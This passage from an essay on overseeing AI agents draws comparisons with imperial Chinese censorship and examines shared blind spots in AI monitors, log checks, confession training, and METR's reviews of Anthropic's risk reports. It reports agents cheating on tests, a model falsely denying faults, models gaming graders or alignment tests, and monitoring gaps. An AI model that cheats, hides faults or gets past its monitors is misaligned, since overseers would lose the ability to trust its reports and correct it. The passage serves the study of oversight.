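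Unlike a touring censor, an AI monitor can read every record, so the company might buy three and expect them to catch almost every bad report. If each monitor misses 20 percent of bad reports and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 percent get past all three.

Now suppose that 15 percent of the bad reports contain a problem that none of the three monitors can detect. Each monitor misses all of these and about 5.9 percent of the others, so it still misses 20 percent overall. But all three together now miss about 15 percent, and a hundred monitors with the same limitation would also miss about 15 percent.

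Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults because they had the same training. If that training included few forged invoices, every copy may fail to detect one. A model's answers usually involve some randomness, so a second copy can catch a fault that the model detects only some of the time, but not one it never detects. Copies that read the same misleading sentence also tend to draw the same wrong conclusion. Models from different companies should have less in common, though developers train them on much of the same public text.

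A mediocre monitor of a different kind can help more than another copy of a good one. If the company replaces one of its three monitors with one that misses 40 percent of bad reports but errs independently of the other two, the share that all three miss falls from 15 to about 6 percent.

The company can look for a shared blind spot by planting faults. If two independent monitors each miss 20 percent of 200 planted faults, both should miss about 8 of them. With the shared blind spot, both would miss about 31. This test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

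Kolt warns that AI monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure does more damage once people rely on the monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors in the argument, but it isn't an independent judge of Claude.

Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If each of three independent monitors wrongly flags 2 percent of sound reports, and a person checks every report that any of them flags, that person will read about 585 sound reports a month. Reading these and the flagged bad reports takes almost 160 hours. Someone reading reports at random would need nearly as long to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one bad report. In comparison, the monitors find nearly all 50, or about 42 if they share the blind spot.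 The company still needs some random reading to learn about the seven or eight bad reports that monitors with a shared blind spot would miss.

To avoid endless rejections like those in Fei and colleagues' Tang team, the monitor should pass a repeated disagreement to a person.

### Checks against logs, tests and files

The software that runs an agent can log every file the agent opens and every command it gives. The company could require each subagent to make statements that a program would check against that log, such as "opened all 14 documents attached to this claim". Another program would check the result itself, for example whether the customer's payment had left the company's account. The programs would report any mismatch to a person.

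This log is more complete than any record emperors had, though it can be trusted only if the agent can't edit it. In the insurance example, a program could use the log to find all 50 bad reports within minutes, because the log would have no entry for a document the subagent never opened. But the program would not catch a subagent that opened all 14 documents and misunderstood one.

Someone also has to read whatever a simple program can't judge. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to the 481 million transcripts, which included subagents' logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2 percent. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would have taken 1,150 people a year. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse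 severity.

This is reassuring, but four known incidents are a weak test of a search. A search with a 20 percent chance of missing each serious incident would still have a 41 percent chance of finding all four. With a 50 percent chance of missing each one, it would have a 6 percent chance. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but a moderately poor one could easily have produced it. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. The first stage did not depend on Claude's judgement in the same way, but it could catch only incidents that left an address or a similar sign in the transcript.

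The same incidents show why a company should check the real state of a system as well as the log. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. A reviewer who believed the instructions could easily have mistaken an attack on a real organisation for part of the exercise. Trying to load a public web page before each test would probably have exposed the mistake.

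A monitor that has stopped working can be just as hard to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen text for dangerous chemical and biological content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists another lapse, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

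When no alarms arrive, the manager can't tell whether the agents are behaving well or the monitor isn't working. The Abbasid caliphs could treat a postmaster's silence as a sign of revolt because they expected regular letters from him. A company can likewise expect regular alarms if it plants one harmless fault a day for the monitor to catch, and it can then treat a day without an alarm as a monitor failure.

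The main drawback of this design is that someone must write a separate check for each kind of claim. Bad checks can also do harm, as when the faulty test in Vaid's experiments encouraged agents to cheat.

### A record of what was left out

Logs of an agent's actions don't directly show what it never saw. Niu proposes that AI systems save a second kind of record with every important answer, listing the material the model used, the documents the search found but excluded, and the passages the system cut for length. Each excluded item would have a few details, such as its date and score, and a standard reason code, such as "duplicate" or "too old". The system would also save the question, the version of the document collection and the cut-off score, so a reviewer could reconstruct the selection.

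In the earlier example, a search kept the ten closest of 5,000 documents and narrowly excluded a report on wrongly rejected benefit claims. Under Niu's proposal, that report would appear in the list of excluded documents if the search had picked it as a candidate.

The official might never read that list, but a reviewer could look for patterns across many such lists. Suppose complaints make up 20 percent of the documents the system finds for 50 questions, and it passes on 500 of those documents. If it treats all kinds alike, about 100 of the 500 should be complaints. If only 10 are, the reviewer has a reason to read some of the excluded complaints, though they may have been less relevant.

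Court registers could show that a memorial was missing, but not that someone had left out part of one, as Wang Tiqian did when he skipped passages. A clerk would have needed almost as long to list everything he had dropped as to pass it on. But search software has already scored the documents it rejects, so saving a list of them takes little extra work.

The record also has gaps. If the search first picks 200 candidates from the 5,000 documents, the other 4,800 appear on no list, so a reviewer should sample some of those too. The lists also don't show which facts the model left out when it summarised the ten documents it received. The committee chairs in Xie and colleagues' experiment left out witnesses' warnings that were in the material they had received, and Niu's record would have listed that material as used.

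Niu does not test the proposal but supports it with a study of specialised legal research tools, which still gave false information in roughly 17 to 33 percent of cases. This finding is a good reason to check the sources a tool cites, but it is little evidence of how often such tools leave out something important.

Three other remedies in the paper deal with approval, scoring and dissent. For approval, Niu proposes a forced delay on high-stakes decisions, during which the person must ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason for approving. The delay would help with the problem of the Ming drafted reply, which took seconds to approve and much longer to check. But a busy official can still write "looks fine" as the reason without checking anything. Niu expects competing companies to avoid such delays, so governments would have to require them through regulation or procurement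 rules.

Niu also wants a safety office that can block a release and does not answer to the people trying to raise the system's scores. An American health algorithm shows the danger of letting a system's builders choose its score. It used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, so it gave sicker Black patients too low a priority until outside researchers examined it. To show its independence, the office would record which releases it had delayed or blocked. That record could also mislead, since an office that wanted to look strict could delay releases over trivial matters.

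Finally, each draft would come with a written counter-argument and a note of how the person settled the disagreement. This would keep objections on file, which the teams in Shen and colleagues' study often failed to do. It works less well if the same model writes both the draft and the objection, because both may leave out the same fact.

### Making it safe to report bad news

The designs so far try to catch an agent that reports badly, but developers can also try to train agents to report their own faults. After each training task, they would ask the agent for a separate account of what it did wrong or left undone. They would score this account only for accuracy, and nothing the agent admitted would lower its score for the task. They would plant faults in some tasks so that they knew what an accurate account should include.

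Suppose an agent earns 10 points for passing a task's tests, and it passes them by cheating. If it loses all 10 by admitting this, and the grader catches 30 percent of hidden cheats, then hiding earns 7 points on average and admitting earns none. If the agent instead keeps its 10 points and earns 2 more for an accurate account, admitting earns 12. The agent then has a reason to report honestly, but it still has a reason to cheat, because failing the tests and reporting that accurately earns only 2. If developers later start deducting points for what agents admit, agents will learn to hide their cheating again, so developers would do better to use the admissions to repair the tests.

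An emperor judged the same official on the state of his province and on his reports about it, so he could hardly score the two separately. Officials also had to believe that the emperor would keep his word, and after Hong Liangji's exile even a pardon did not reassure the censors. A developer can apply the same scoring rule in every training task, so the agent can form habits around what the rule actually rewards. Its beliefs may still matter, since the late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' study changed its behaviour according to what it had learned about the grader from documents.

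Researchers at OpenAI tried a method like this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025). They trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty. When the model had lied or hidden a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly.

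Other evidence on models' honesty about their faults is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 was candid in Vaid's study, but one of OpenAI's agents made a false denial. A model might also confess because it has learned that graders favour confessions, and its honesty could then fail in the cases where nobody can check. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same doubt about companies' alignment tests, because it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

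Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. Developers can make this reasoning less reliable by grading it, because training may then teach a model to write reasoning that graders like. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

Even an honest agent can report only the faults it has detected, so a subagent that skips a file and doesn't detect the error won't report it. Developers also have to reward accurate reports, not the number of faults admitted. Otherwise the agent may invent faults, as officials in Miao and colleagues' model would invent disasters if reporting alone earned too large a reward.

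Honest reporting also makes a system look worse. If the insurance company switches to more honest agents, recorded faults may rise from 10 a month to 50 while the quality of the work stays the same. A manager who judges agents by recorded faults would switch back to the less honest ones.

### Rotation and fear of punishment

Rotation limits the time officials have to exchange favours or take revenge, but a subagent often exists for only one job. Its replacement is usually another copy of the same model, with the same habits from training, although Vaid's study suggests that the replacement picks up little cheating from its predecessor's notes.

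Switching to another company's model is a bigger change than replacing one copy of a model with another. It resembles the Qing practice of taking reports from both bondservants and governors. The company making the switch would first have to test the new model on its own work.

Punishment carries over to AI agents even less well. Kolt points out that they don't, by default, value money, freedom or reputation. Developers could perhaps train them to, but an agent that cared about its own money would have interests that compete with its user's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Dismissing an agent is also difficult if a business can't function without it. And much of the harm that agents do comes from lack of competence, which punishment can't fix.

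The companies that build and use AI agents have money and reputations to lose, so penalties can affect them. But a government that fined companies for every fault they reported would probably receive fewer reports, as would an emperor who punished magistrates for the bad harvests they reported.

### Inspection by permission

An AI company is in a similar position to a provincial governor, because it knows far more about its models than outsiders do and writes the main reports on them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

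In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

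The inspectors had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The inspection was narrow because Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on the internal report, like a court judging a province from the governor's own memorial. They could find weak arguments in the report, but not incidents that Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and details of method, but none of its conclusions.

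The access Anthropic gives METR has varied. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In November, Anthropic shared much more, including a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that by July the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

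This time Anthropic could redact only unpublished information, and METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

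The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an inspection. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, when METR had seen only one report. METR had seen far more by the November assessment, but Anthropic removed a great deal from it, so readers had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that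 also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

The point about authority is hard to answer, because a Ming inspector got his authority from the court, while METR works inside Anthropic on terms that Anthropic has agreed to and could withdraw. But an inspector without authority can still be useful. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about the warning threshold, and Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for METR.

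Inspecting several companies on similar terms would make it easier to notice when one withholds information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed no information important to its conclusions.

Inspectors would need agreed ways to judge risk as well as more authority. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An inspector who suspected a granary keeper could weigh the grain and compare it with the accounts, but one with full access to an AI company would still have to decide what evidence would show that a risk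 is "low".
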